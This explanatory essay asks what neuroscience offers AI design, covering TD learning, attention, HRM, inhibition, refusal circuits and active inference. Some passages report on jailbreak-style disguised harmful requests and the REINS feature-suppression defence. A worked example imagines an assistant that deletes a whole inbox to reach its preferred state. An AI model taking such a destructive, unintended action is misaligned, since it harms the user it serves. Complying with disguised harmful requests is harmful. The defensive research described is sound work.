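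The method also works only in some conditions. Van de Ven and Tolias tested it in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) by teaching networks the ten digits two at a time. When they told the network which pair a digit came from, it got about 99% right, compared with 87% for an unprotected network. When it had to choose among all ten digits, it got about 20% right, the same as an unprotected network. Networks that were also trained on generated examples of earlier digits got about 91% on this harder test. Protecting synapses may be one part of how animals retain what they learn, but it was not enough by itself for the harder test.

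### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

An agent often receives a reward long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles the delay by having the agent estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, and correct each estimate when it reaches the next situation. The error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the value of the new situation, V(s) is the value of the previous one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

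Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a monkey then gets juice worth 10, and γ is 0.9. At first every value is 0, so the juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the light's value changes by a tenth of each error, it rises to 1, and the next error is 9. After many repetitions the light's value is 10. The juice then produces no error, since 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, but the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

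Dopamine neurons in Wolfram Schultz's monkeys behaved much like this. They fired in a burst when the monkeys got unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice rather than at the juice itself, and their firing dropped when the expected juice didn't come. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the similarity in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

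By then TD learning was about a decade old. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed it in the 1980s, with a strong interest in how animals learn. Gershman compares their 1981 and 1990 publications on animal conditioning, which drew on largely the same data. Only the later one used TD learning, which they had worked out in between by clarifying the problem a learner has to solve. Gershman argues that if the data had been a strong inspiration, they would have had the algorithm in 1981. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since an inspiration can take years to work out. But the inspiration came from the study of animal behaviour, and the relevant findings about dopamine came too late to shape the design.

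A second idea later moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 AI researchers improved Atari-playing agents by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Dabney and colleagues then looked for something similar in recordings of mouse dopamine neurons, and reported it in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020). In their account, some cells give more weight to pleasant surprises and others to disappointments. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a cell that weighs pleasant surprises and disappointments equally settles on predicting 5. One that gives pleasant surprises three times the weight settles on 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Together the cells represent the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. The recorded cells did differ in this way. The reward size at which a cell's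 response changed from a dip to a burst varied with its bias.

Some neuroscientists now dispute that dopamine carries the TD error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in mice to test TD learning against an alternative. They concluded that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to what caused it. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) found evidence that dopamine sets how fast mice learn, a different role from carrying the error. Qian and colleagues, including Gershman, defended the TD account in 2025. In their experiment, an odour that predicted a reward evoked less dopamine when the mice also received unannounced rewards, but the drop was smaller when a different odour announced the extra rewards. A TD model reproduced this pattern, but the alternative did not. The dispute is hard to settle because a TD model's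 predictions depend on how the modeller assumes the animal divides a task into situations.

TD learning works in machines whether or not the brain uses it. The dispute over dopamine does affect a more modest use of neuroscience, which Gershman calls convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a clue that the algorithm is good, at least for building human-like intelligence. Gershman considers such a match neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good. The clue is also weaker when researchers disagree about whether the brain uses the algorithm, as they do in the case of dopamine.

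### Attention in transformers

The transformer has influenced current AI more than any of these methods, and the dispute over how much it draws on the brain centres on its attention mechanism. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, by Rajesh Rao and colleagues, describes this mechanism in a short historical passage as emulating "covert attention", the brain's ability to shift its focus without moving the eyes. A survey by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise lists attention among innovations that mirror processes in the brain.

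In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano rejects the comparison between transformer attention and human attention. A transformer's attention assigns a strength to the relationship between every pair of words in a text, whereas a person's attention selectively changes how the brain processes information, depending on expectations and intentions. Transformer attention is also awkward for neurons to compute because it multiplies one set of activities by another, while most operations in a neural network multiply activities by stored weights.

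Buonomano's larger objection concerns time. Brains hold recent information in continuing activity, which recurrent networks imitate by feeding their activity back into themselves. A transformer has no such internal dynamics. It receives the words of a text at once, each tagged with its position, and keeps track of what it has produced by adding each new word to its input. Buonomano observes that ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before answering a question without running a separate program.

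The inventors' recollections in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* help show where the idea of attention came from. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau was working with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio on a translation network that had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed set of numbers before translating it. Bengio compares this to reading a whole French book and then writing the English version from memory. Bahdanau wanted the network to refer back to the relevant source words as it produced each new one. He remembers thinking of school translation exercises, where students look back and forth between the two texts. The network gave each source word a weight and took a weighted average. Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

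Bengio knew of earlier research on attention in computer vision, cognitive science and neuroscience. But Bahdanau recalls that the idea arose independently of earlier cognitive science papers, and he considers it inevitable once computers were fast enough. Attention owes something to watching how people translate. In Marr's terms, that is a lesson about the problem being solved and perhaps the procedure for solving it. Neither inventor describes taking the idea from a brain circuit, and given Buonomano's points about the mathematics, "emulates" is a poor description.

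### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who helped develop TD learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. This helped at first, but general methods that could use growing computing power did better in the long run. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

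The cases above mostly fit this conclusion. The ideas that lasted were general and needed little computation, such as sharing weights, reusing data and learning from prediction errors, and engineers dropped biological detail that hindered them. But the lesson depends on abundant computing power. Gershman thinks biology may be a better guide where energy is scarce. He once suggested that a new institute at Harvard limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the institute did not do so.

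Marblestone accepts much of this history, including that the transformer owes little to the brain, but thinks engineers can still learn something important from the brain about training signals, the losses or rewards that determine what a system learns. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but underexplored the third. Evolution seems to have given animals many specialised signals, such as innate rewards for play and social bonding, and researchers might be able to find out how they work.

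This reply partly avoids Sutton's argument. More computing power helps a system get more of whatever its designers reward, but the designers still have to decide what to reward. However, engineers have made a lot of progress on training signals without neuroscience, by training systems to predict text, using people's ratings and rewarding answers that a computer can check. Marblestone says the biological programme would need large brain-mapping projects and years of work, so for now it is a hypothesis about where to look. He also concedes that the theory he favours has little relevance to AI safety if LLMs turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

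### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Most of the older cases lack a clean test of whether the biologically inspired component was responsible for the system's performance, but a recent one has such a test. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a small network, HRM, based on three features of the brain: the cortex has a hierarchy of areas, higher areas work on slower timescales than lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine its representations repeatedly.

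HRM has a fast module L for detailed computation and a slow module H for planning. At each step i, given an input x,

L(i) = f(L(i−1), H(i−1), x)

H(i) = g(H(i−1), L(i−1)) if i is a multiple of T, and otherwise H(i) = H(i−1)

The fast module runs for T steps while the plan stays fixed. Then the slow module updates the plan, which gives the fast module a new starting point. Recurrent networks tend to settle into a stable state early, after which further steps achieve little. The regular restarts are meant to prevent this. Both modules run inside an outer loop, where the network produces an answer and determines whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, it runs again from where it left off, up to a fixed number of rounds.

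Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM scored about 41% on the public puzzles, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Posts about the result drew millions of views on social media, and many readers took it as a success for brain-inspired design.

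ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles that were not public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which the testers still considered impressive for such a small model. The 9-point drop was at the high end of normal variation, and they saw no sign that HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%.

The testers also carried out a series of ablations, in which they replaced or removed one component at a time and measured the effect.

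| Change to HRM | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow up to eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Use a fixed number of passes instead of a learned decision to stop | A few points lower |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
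| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same |

The transformer was a fairly strict baseline, with the same number of weights and the same training procedure as HRM, and the testers had not tuned it. With a single pass, the two models performed equally well. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. The fast and slow modules, HRM's most distinctive borrowing from the brain, therefore contributed little.

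The outer loop contributed much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The training data mattered too. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code it must see in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from learning solutions to the specific tasks in the test by training on their worked examples, but not their answers.

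The brain may have inspired the refinement loop, but engineers could also have reached it from earlier work in computing. Wang and colleagues cited the brain's feedback connections as a source of repeated refinement, and they linked the loop's training method to neural oscillations. But the *Universal Transformer* (2018) had already combined a refinement loop with a learned decision to stop, and improving a guess step by step is a standard technique in numerical computing. Wang and colleagues also describe their fast and slow modules as "conceptual abstractions" that do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

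Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single network. In each of up to 16 rounds, the network repeatedly updates a working state and then uses it to improve the current answer. ARC Prize (2025) reports that this model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM. Another entry, CompressARC, had only 76,000 weights and no training before it started each puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set by searching for the shortest description of each puzzle, an idea from information theory.

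General-purpose models have since overtaken all of these on the harder benchmark. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These models use far more data and computation than HRM, so the comparison does not show which design learns more from a thousand tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model is better evidence on that question because it removed HRM's hierarchy and improved on its result.

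## Does inhibition in the brain show how to build AI that holds back?

About one in five neurons in the cortex is inhibitory, meaning its signals make other neurons less likely to fire. When a drug or disease blocks those signals, the person may have a seizure. People also call it inhibition when someone holds back an angry reply. One could easily argue from this that brains need inhibition to stay under control, that AI systems have nothing like it, and that engineers should therefore add some to make AI hold back from harmful actions.

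This argument uses "inhibition" for three different things: cells suppressing the cells they connect to, circuits holding a cell's activity down when its neighbours are active, and a person withholding an action. Safe AI needs something like the third, self-restraint. A seizure shows only that inhibitory cells normally stop activity from spreading out of control, and a person with healthy inhibitory cells can still lack self-restraint.

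### Inhibitory cells and Dale's principle

AI systems have something like the inhibition found between brain cells. If an artificial unit has a negative weight on an input, the unit becomes less active when that input rises. Wang, Powell and colleagues, in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that networks need such weights. If no weight is negative, and no unit's output falls when its total input rises, then raising an input can never lower the network's output. Such a network could not learn to open a door when a bell rings but keep it shut if an alarm is also on. Every LLM therefore contains a vast number of inhibitory connections, whether it behaves well or badly.

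Ordinary networks do differ from brains in another way, because a unit in an ordinary network can excite one unit and inhibit another. Under Dale's principle, a neuron releases the same neurotransmitters at all its synapses, so it normally either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits all of them, though a few neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory neurotransmitters.

Networks that obey Dale's principle usually learn worse than standard ones. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Learning to live with Dale's principle* with a design in which excitatory units reach the next layer both directly and through a separate group of inhibitory units. If the direct weight is 0.5 and the indirect route has weights of 0.8 and 1, the net effect is 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3, so an excitatory unit can suppress another one without violating the principle. These networks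 learned as well as standard ones.

The simpler approach is to label each unit excitatory or inhibitory and forbid its weights from changing sign. In *Learning better with Dale's Law*, Li, Cornford and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks built this way do worse than standard ones. When networks had to recognise handwritten digits one row at a time, the simple version scored 2.3 percentage points below a standard network. Letting weights change sign recovered only about 1 point, so Dale's principle itself was a fairly small handicap. The starting weights mattered more, because they amplified signals far more in some directions than in others. When the researchers gave the simple networks the amplification pattern of a standard network at the start, errors fell by about 2 points.

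Two papers report that following Dale's principle can even help. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents EISep, a network whose units can switch between excitatory and inhibitory during training. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) presents a network in which each unit is replaced by a small circuit with an "on" channel for positive values and an "off" channel for negative ones, somewhat like the retina.

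| Network obeying Dale's principle | Test | Its accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EISep | 20 simple cognitive tasks | 96.99% | 96.54% |
| EISep | The same tasks, with both networks using EISep's method for setting starting weights | 96.99% | 97.05% |
| On-off circuits | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories) | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| On-off circuits | Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 categories) | 42.3% | 37.1% |

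EISep's small lead on the cognitive tasks disappeared once the ordinary network had the same kind of starting weights. EISep also forgot less when it learned tasks one after another and earned more reward in two simulated control problems, and starting weights alone didn't explain those gains. But its advantage was much weaker on vision and algorithmic tasks, and it did worse when the researchers fixed each unit's sign from the start, which is closer to what most neurons do. Older designs that obey the principle scored between 61% and 83% on the cognitive tasks, including versions of Cornford's design, which had matched standard networks in Li's tests. Such results therefore depend heavily on the task and the training method.

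The on-off network's 5-point lead on Tiny ImageNet is more impressive, since the ordinary network had as many units. But the networks differ in both their paired channels and their sign constraints, and Abel and Ullman credit the paired channels for the lead. The networks are also small, because Abel and Ullman aimed to explain how a brain could learn under Dale's principle.

These comparisons measure accuracy, forgetting and reward. *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* (Haber and Schneidman, 2022) reports a result somewhat closer to safety, which is that networks obeying Dale's principle are less affected by random noise in their connections. Such a network would be more likely to keep doing whatever it had learned to do, including anything harmful.

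### Inhibitory circuits and normalisation

In many parts of the brain, a cell's response depends on how active its neighbours are. Neuroscientists often describe this with a formula called divisive normalisation:

Rᵢ = xᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ xⱼⁿ)

Here xᵢ is the input to a cell, Rᵢ is its response, and the sum covers the cell and its neighbours. The exponent n sets how steeply responses grow, and the constant σ sets how strong the inputs must be before the neighbours' activity matters much.

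Suppose two cells have inputs of 3 and 4, n is 2 and σ is 5. The denominator is 25 + 9 + 16 = 50, so the responses are 9/50 = 0.18 and 16/50 = 0.32. If both inputs double to 6 and 8, the denominator is 25 + 36 + 64 = 125, and the responses are 36/125 = 0.288 and 64/125 = 0.512. The first response is about 56% of the second in both cases. This is useful in vision, for example, because the relative strength of the parts of a scene stays the same when the brightness changes. The cells also suppress each other. If only the second input rises, from 4 to 8, the first cell's response drops from 0.18 to 9/98 ≈ 0.09, although its own input hasn't changed.

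But this kind of suppression never changes which response is strongest, because the circuit divides all of them by the same number. If the cells represented possible actions, the agent would still favour the action with the strongest response. If the agent acted only when a response passed a threshold, normalisation could make it hesitate when two responses were equally strong, but it would hesitate whether or not the actions were harmful.

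Engineers have tested a similar operation. AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current AI boom, used local response normalisation, which reduced a unit's activity when units for other features were active at the same place in the image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared this to lateral inhibition, the suppression of neurons by their neighbours, and reported that it lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. Two years later, Simonyan and Zisserman tried it in one of their VGG networks, which were deeper than AlexNet. The error rate was 29.7% with it and 29.6% without it, and it used extra memory and time, so they left it out of their other networks.

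The kind of normalisation that lasted came from a different line of work. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced layer normalisation in 2016 to make training faster, as an alternative to an earlier method that needed statistics from a whole batch of examples. The formula is

ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / √(s² + c)

where zᵢ is a unit's summed input, μ and s² are the mean and variance across the layer, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Values of 1, 2 and 6 become about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4, and so do values of 10, 20 and 60. Most LLMs use this operation or a close relative throughout the network. They therefore already have a counterpart to the circuits that keep activity within bounds, and it operates on harmful and harmless outputs alike.

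In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) investigated whether inhibitory cells could perform layer normalisation. They trained small networks to recognise pictures of clothing whose brightness varied at random. The inhibitory units learned to keep the excitatory units' activity close to the target mean and variance, but the networks still did worse than ones with built-in layer normalisation. This was because layer normalisation also changes the error signals that adjust the weights during training. When the researchers normalised those signals too, the networks matched the ones with built-in layer normalisation, and subtracting the mean from the errors was enough to achieve this.

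Eyono and colleagues warn that random changes in brightness make the mean unusually important, so their result may not hold for other tasks. It probably doesn't carry over to LLMs in general, since many recent ones use a variant called RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. Eyono and colleagues also infer in the opposite direction, from a successful engineering method to a hypothesis about the brain.

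Adding lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units suppress each other, to small networks has given mixed results. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tested it as one of seven mechanisms intended to help a network move from memorising examples to learning the general rule. Regulating each unit's activity helped most, while lateral inhibition was among those with smaller or less consistent effects. In *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, Park, Zhang and Choe (2025) added connections within a layer of a small image network and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 58.6%. The number of weights stayed the same, but the best version passed signals through the new connections repeatedly, which is much like having more layers, so the gain can't be attributed to inhibition.

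### How people stop an action

Psychologists often study self-restraint with the stop-signal task. A participant presses a left or right key according to an arrow on a screen. On some trials, typically a quarter, a tone sounds just after the arrow appears, and the participant has to withhold the press. This is harder when the tone comes later.

Logan and Cowan, in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (1984), explained performance as a race. A "go" process starts with the arrow and a "stop" process starts with the tone, and the one that finishes first determines what happens. The participant presses the key despite the tone if

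go time < delay before the tone + stop time

A successful stop produces no movement to time, but the model lets us estimate how long stopping takes. Suppose someone's median time to press is 500 milliseconds, and they fail to stop half the time when the tone comes 280 milliseconds after the arrow. The failures should be the faster half of their presses, so the stop process must finish at about 500 milliseconds, about 220 milliseconds after the tone. The model correctly predicts that presses on failed trials are faster than average. It also assumes that the two processes don't affect each other, but Bissett, Jones, Poldrack and Logan reported in 2021 that this assumption fails badly when the tone comes very early.

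According to an influential account by Aron, Robbins and Poldrack, the stop command comes from the right inferior frontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. People with damage there tend to stop more slowly. The command travels to the subthalamic nucleus, part of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia. Cells in the subthalamic nucleus excite the output cells of the basal ganglia, which inhibit the thalamus and so keep it from helping to produce the movement. A movement starts when inhibitory cells elsewhere in the basal ganglia silence the same output cells, which frees the thalamus to act.

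In this account, some excitatory cells help people stop and some inhibitory cells help them act. An engineer who copied the circuit and strengthened the wrong inhibitory cells would make the system more impulsive. This is the clearest reason not to assume that a system with inhibitory cells can restrain itself.

Researchers disagree about what the frontal region does. Hampshire and colleagues (2010) found that it responded when people detected an important signal, whether or not the signal called for stopping. It may therefore help people notice the tone rather than cancel the movement. This is the weakness of reverse inference again, and the two jobs would suggest different components to an engineer.

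Psychologists also doubt that self-restraint is a single ability. Duckworth and Kern (2011) pooled 282 samples with more than 33,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.27 between different measures of self-control. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in another. Correlations were weakest for laboratory tests of executive function, the category that includes the stop-signal task. Poor measurement may be part of the reason. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) pointed out that the classic tasks became popular because nearly everyone shows the effect they measure, which makes them bad at distinguishing between people. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that people have several separate kinds of restraint, but they give engineers little reason to expect that copying the circuit for cancelling a key press would also produce patience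 or honesty.

The task also leaves out the hardest part of self-restraint, which is judging when to stop. The experimenter decides that and signals it with a tone whose meaning the participant already knows. In ordinary life, people have to judge for themselves whether a remark would be cruel or a plan is reckless.

### Suppression inside language models

Suppression can still affect whether an LLM holds back. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using tools that pick out features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found features that lead the model to say it cannot answer and that are active by default when someone asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which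 sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially turned on the familiar-name features, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

The circuit also fails without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model didn't know the answer. On this account, the suppression worked properly, but the signal controlling it was wrong.

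The circuit resembles the basal ganglia in one respect, since both hold back a response until something releases it. Training produced the model's circuit without anyone copying the brain. By Gershman's standard of convergence, this is a modest clue that withholding by default is a good design. But computer scientists had reached the same idea without neuroscience. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems deny access unless there is a specific reason to grant it.

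Engineers can also suppress features deliberately. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REINS* on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Their method first has the model begin a reply that the user doesn't see. It finds the features that contributed most to that beginning and sets them to zero while the model generates its actual reply. It also strengthens a fixed set of features that are active when the model writes refusals.

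The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. To check for side effects, they counted how often each method changed the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions.

| Method | Harmful replies | Clear refusals | Exam answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Suppressing random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
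| Best earlier method tested | 43.7% | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| REINS on every prompt | 26.3% | 63.7% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 0.1% |

The comparison with random features shows that it matters which features the method suppresses. The starting rate of 90% is high partly because the researchers had revised the requests until this model complied with most of them. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, gave harmful replies to only about 15% of the requests without intervention, so a stronger model may need this method less. The figures also depend on which AI judge rates the replies. Across nine models without REINS, one judge rated 73% of replies harmful and another 46%.

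Suppression alone was also not enough. It reduced harmful replies, but many of the new replies were harmless text that never declined the request. The model gave clear refusals much more reliably when the researchers also strengthened the refusal features. A mechanism that stops an AI agent similarly needs to leave it with something sensible to do next, because an agent that halts partway through moving a customer's files might leave some of them missing from both the old location and the new one.

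The method's name includes the word "inhibitory," but Ding and colleagues justify the design by how the model behaves, so their justification doesn't depend on any finding about neurons.

### Knowing when to stop

REINS did much less damage to the model's other abilities when a gate controlled its use. The gate compares the pattern of features that a prompt activates with the pattern typical of harmful prompts, and turns on REINS only if the two are similar enough. Without the gate, REINS lowered accuracy on two sets of exam questions by about 5 points each. With the gate, accuracy was almost unchanged, and the model refused harmful requests nearly as often as without it.

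Such a judgment has to be very accurate when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate stops 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it correctly stops 95 and wrongly stops 999, so about 91% of its stops are mistakes. Stronger suppression would not reduce these mistakes. Requiring stronger evidence of harm before stopping a request would, but it would also let more harmful requests through.

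A model's safety judgment also has to control what the model does. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a risk while reasoning and still help. The paper compares models that had the same safety training, some of which went through an additional training stage beforehand. The additional stage made little difference to how well the models worked out what a disguised request was really asking for (within 2 percentage points in all three models tested). The two groups first differed at the next step, in whether a safety judgment controlled the reply.

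The race model is also useful for thinking about timing in AI. In one case studied by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a disguised request before it had put together what the request meant. It then finished the sentence before refusing, apparently because of features that keep text grammatical. This looks like a race in which the stop process started late. Stopping an action in time is often easier for software than for a brain, because engineers can hold an agent's action until a check is complete, however long the check takes. A person whose hand is already moving has only a fraction of a second to stop it.

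Some proposals borrow directly from research on human self-restraint. *Think Before You Act* (2026) traces people's ability to follow rules to the prefrontal cortex, citing imaging studies in which the region was active while people followed rules or norms. It maps three human capacities onto AI agents: suppressing an impulse, keeping the relevant rules in mind, and switching rules when the situation changes. Without the anatomy, the advice is that an agent should keep its rules available, check its plans against them, and use the rules that fit the situation. This is good advice, but someone could give it without knowing any neuroscience, and the anatomy doesn't help an agent tell whether a particular plan breaks a rule.

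*When to Think Deeply* (2026) makes a more modest claim. In its system for solving maths problems, a fast process produces a candidate answer, and a controller either releases that answer or suppresses it and switches to slower reasoning. The paper cites research on stopping but describes the connection as a computational analogy, not a claim about biology. This is a reasonable way to draw ideas from neuroscience. The paper also acknowledges that the threshold for suppression may need resetting when the models or the data change.

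Neuroscience would be more useful for building AI that holds back if it explained how people recognise that an action would do harm. One possible cue is the sight or sound of another's distress, which restrains aggression in some animals. Stop-signal experiments cannot test how people recognise harm, because the experimenter tells them when to stop.

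## Does predictive processing make AI safer?

According to theories of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. Drawing on these theories, some researchers hope to train artificial networks with the brain's learning rule, and some regard LLMs as brain-like because they predict words. Others argue that systems designed around prediction would be safer because they would keep track of their own uncertainty and have goals that people could read and check.

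### Predictions down, errors up

The best-known theory in the family is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. The cortex has a hierarchy of areas, and connections between them usually run in both directions. In the model, each area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity. The lower area compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends back only the difference, called the prediction error. The higher area then adjusts its estimate of what is in view to reduce the error. The errors also change the connection strengths, but more slowly, so that later predictions improve.

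How far an estimate moves depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a higher area expects a value of 10, with a variance of 4, and the senses report 14, with a variance of 1. The error is 4, and the new estimate is

10 + 4/(4 + 1) × 4 = 13.2

The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the senses were much noisier, with a variance of 16, the fraction would be 4/20 and the estimate would rise only to 10.8.

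A network can reach the answer in small steps. When the estimate is x, the error from below pushes it up with strength (14 − x)/1, and the prior expectation pulls it back with strength (x − 10)/4. The estimate rises from 10, where the push is 4 and the pull is 0, and stops at 13.2, where both are 0.8. The network weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Precision interests people who work on safety because a system with accurate precisions would have a number for how much to trust each source.

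### The evidence from brains

Rao and Ballard used the model to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond less to a long line than to a short one. In natural scenes, a short segment usually belongs to a longer line. A higher area that has learned this predicts the long line well, so little error remains. But divisive normalisation, in which neighbouring cells reduce each other's responses, can also explain the weaker response, and it involves no prediction.

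Later recordings gave the theory more direct support. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, whose first author is Rao, cites studies that found cells in the visual and auditory cortex encoding predictions or prediction errors. It also cites a study of face-selective areas. Images that evoked large early responses in the higher areas then evoked less activity in the lower ones, as if predictions from the higher areas had cancelled some of it.

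Critics point out that surprising stimuli are usually also rare. Cells respond less to a stimulus that has just been repeated, so a strong response to something new may occur because the cells are rested, not because a prediction failed. Westerberg and colleagues tried to separate surprise from rarity in *Stimulus History, Not Expectation, Drives Sensory Prediction Errors in Mammalian Cortex* (2024). They accustomed mice and monkeys to a sequence in which the last image differed from the others, then sometimes surprised them by repeating the earlier image. Cells in higher areas responded to the surprise, but those in the early visual areas, where the theory also predicts errors, mostly did not. We can be fairly confident that expectations influence perception, but much less confident that the whole cortex works the way Rao and Ballard described.

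### Free energy and active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended predictive coding into a general account of perception, learning and action. Its central quantity is variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)] = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is an observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. In the system's model, p(s, o) is the probability of the state and the observation together, p(s|o) is the probability of the state given the observation, and p(o) is the probability of the observation. The system's current belief about the state is q(s), and E_q is an average over that belief. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise. Since KL is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

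Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has rained, then sees a wet pavement. The pavement has a 90% chance of being wet if it has rained and a 10% chance if it hasn't, so the overall probability of a wet pavement is 50% and the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the person still believes that the chance of rain is 50%, free energy is 1.20. Updating that belief to 90%, as Bayes' rule prescribes, lowers free energy to 0.69. Perception can't lower it further, but learning a better model or changing the observation can.

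Changing the observation is the job of active inference, in which the system also chooses actions to bring about what it expects. It scores each plan π by its expected free energy, which *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes as

G(π) = Σ_τ E_q[ln q(s_τ|π) − ln p(s_τ, o_τ)]

The sum runs over future times τ, q(s_τ|π) is the state the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and the average covers the predicted states and observations. The lower the score, the better the plan. The important change is in p, which now describes the future the agent prefers. For a single moment, the score splits into two parts, as Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*:

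G(π) = KL[q(s|π) ‖ p(s)] + E_q[H(p(o|s))]

They call the first part risk, which is the distance between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. The second part is ambiguity, which uses the entropy H to measure how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. An agent that minimises ambiguity prefers situations in which it can tell what is going on.

The theory thus represents preferences as expectations. Suppose an assistant's designer wants a tidy inbox and gives "the inbox is empty at five o'clock" a probability of 99%. The assistant predicts a 70% chance of finishing in time if it answers the messages one by one, so the risk of that plan is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01), or about 0.78. It predicts a 99% chance of an empty inbox if it deletes everything, so the risk of that plan is 0. If the two plans are equally ambiguous, the assistant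 chooses the one with less risk and deletes everything. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on robot control, notes that people sometimes call such prior preferences the agent's "desires".

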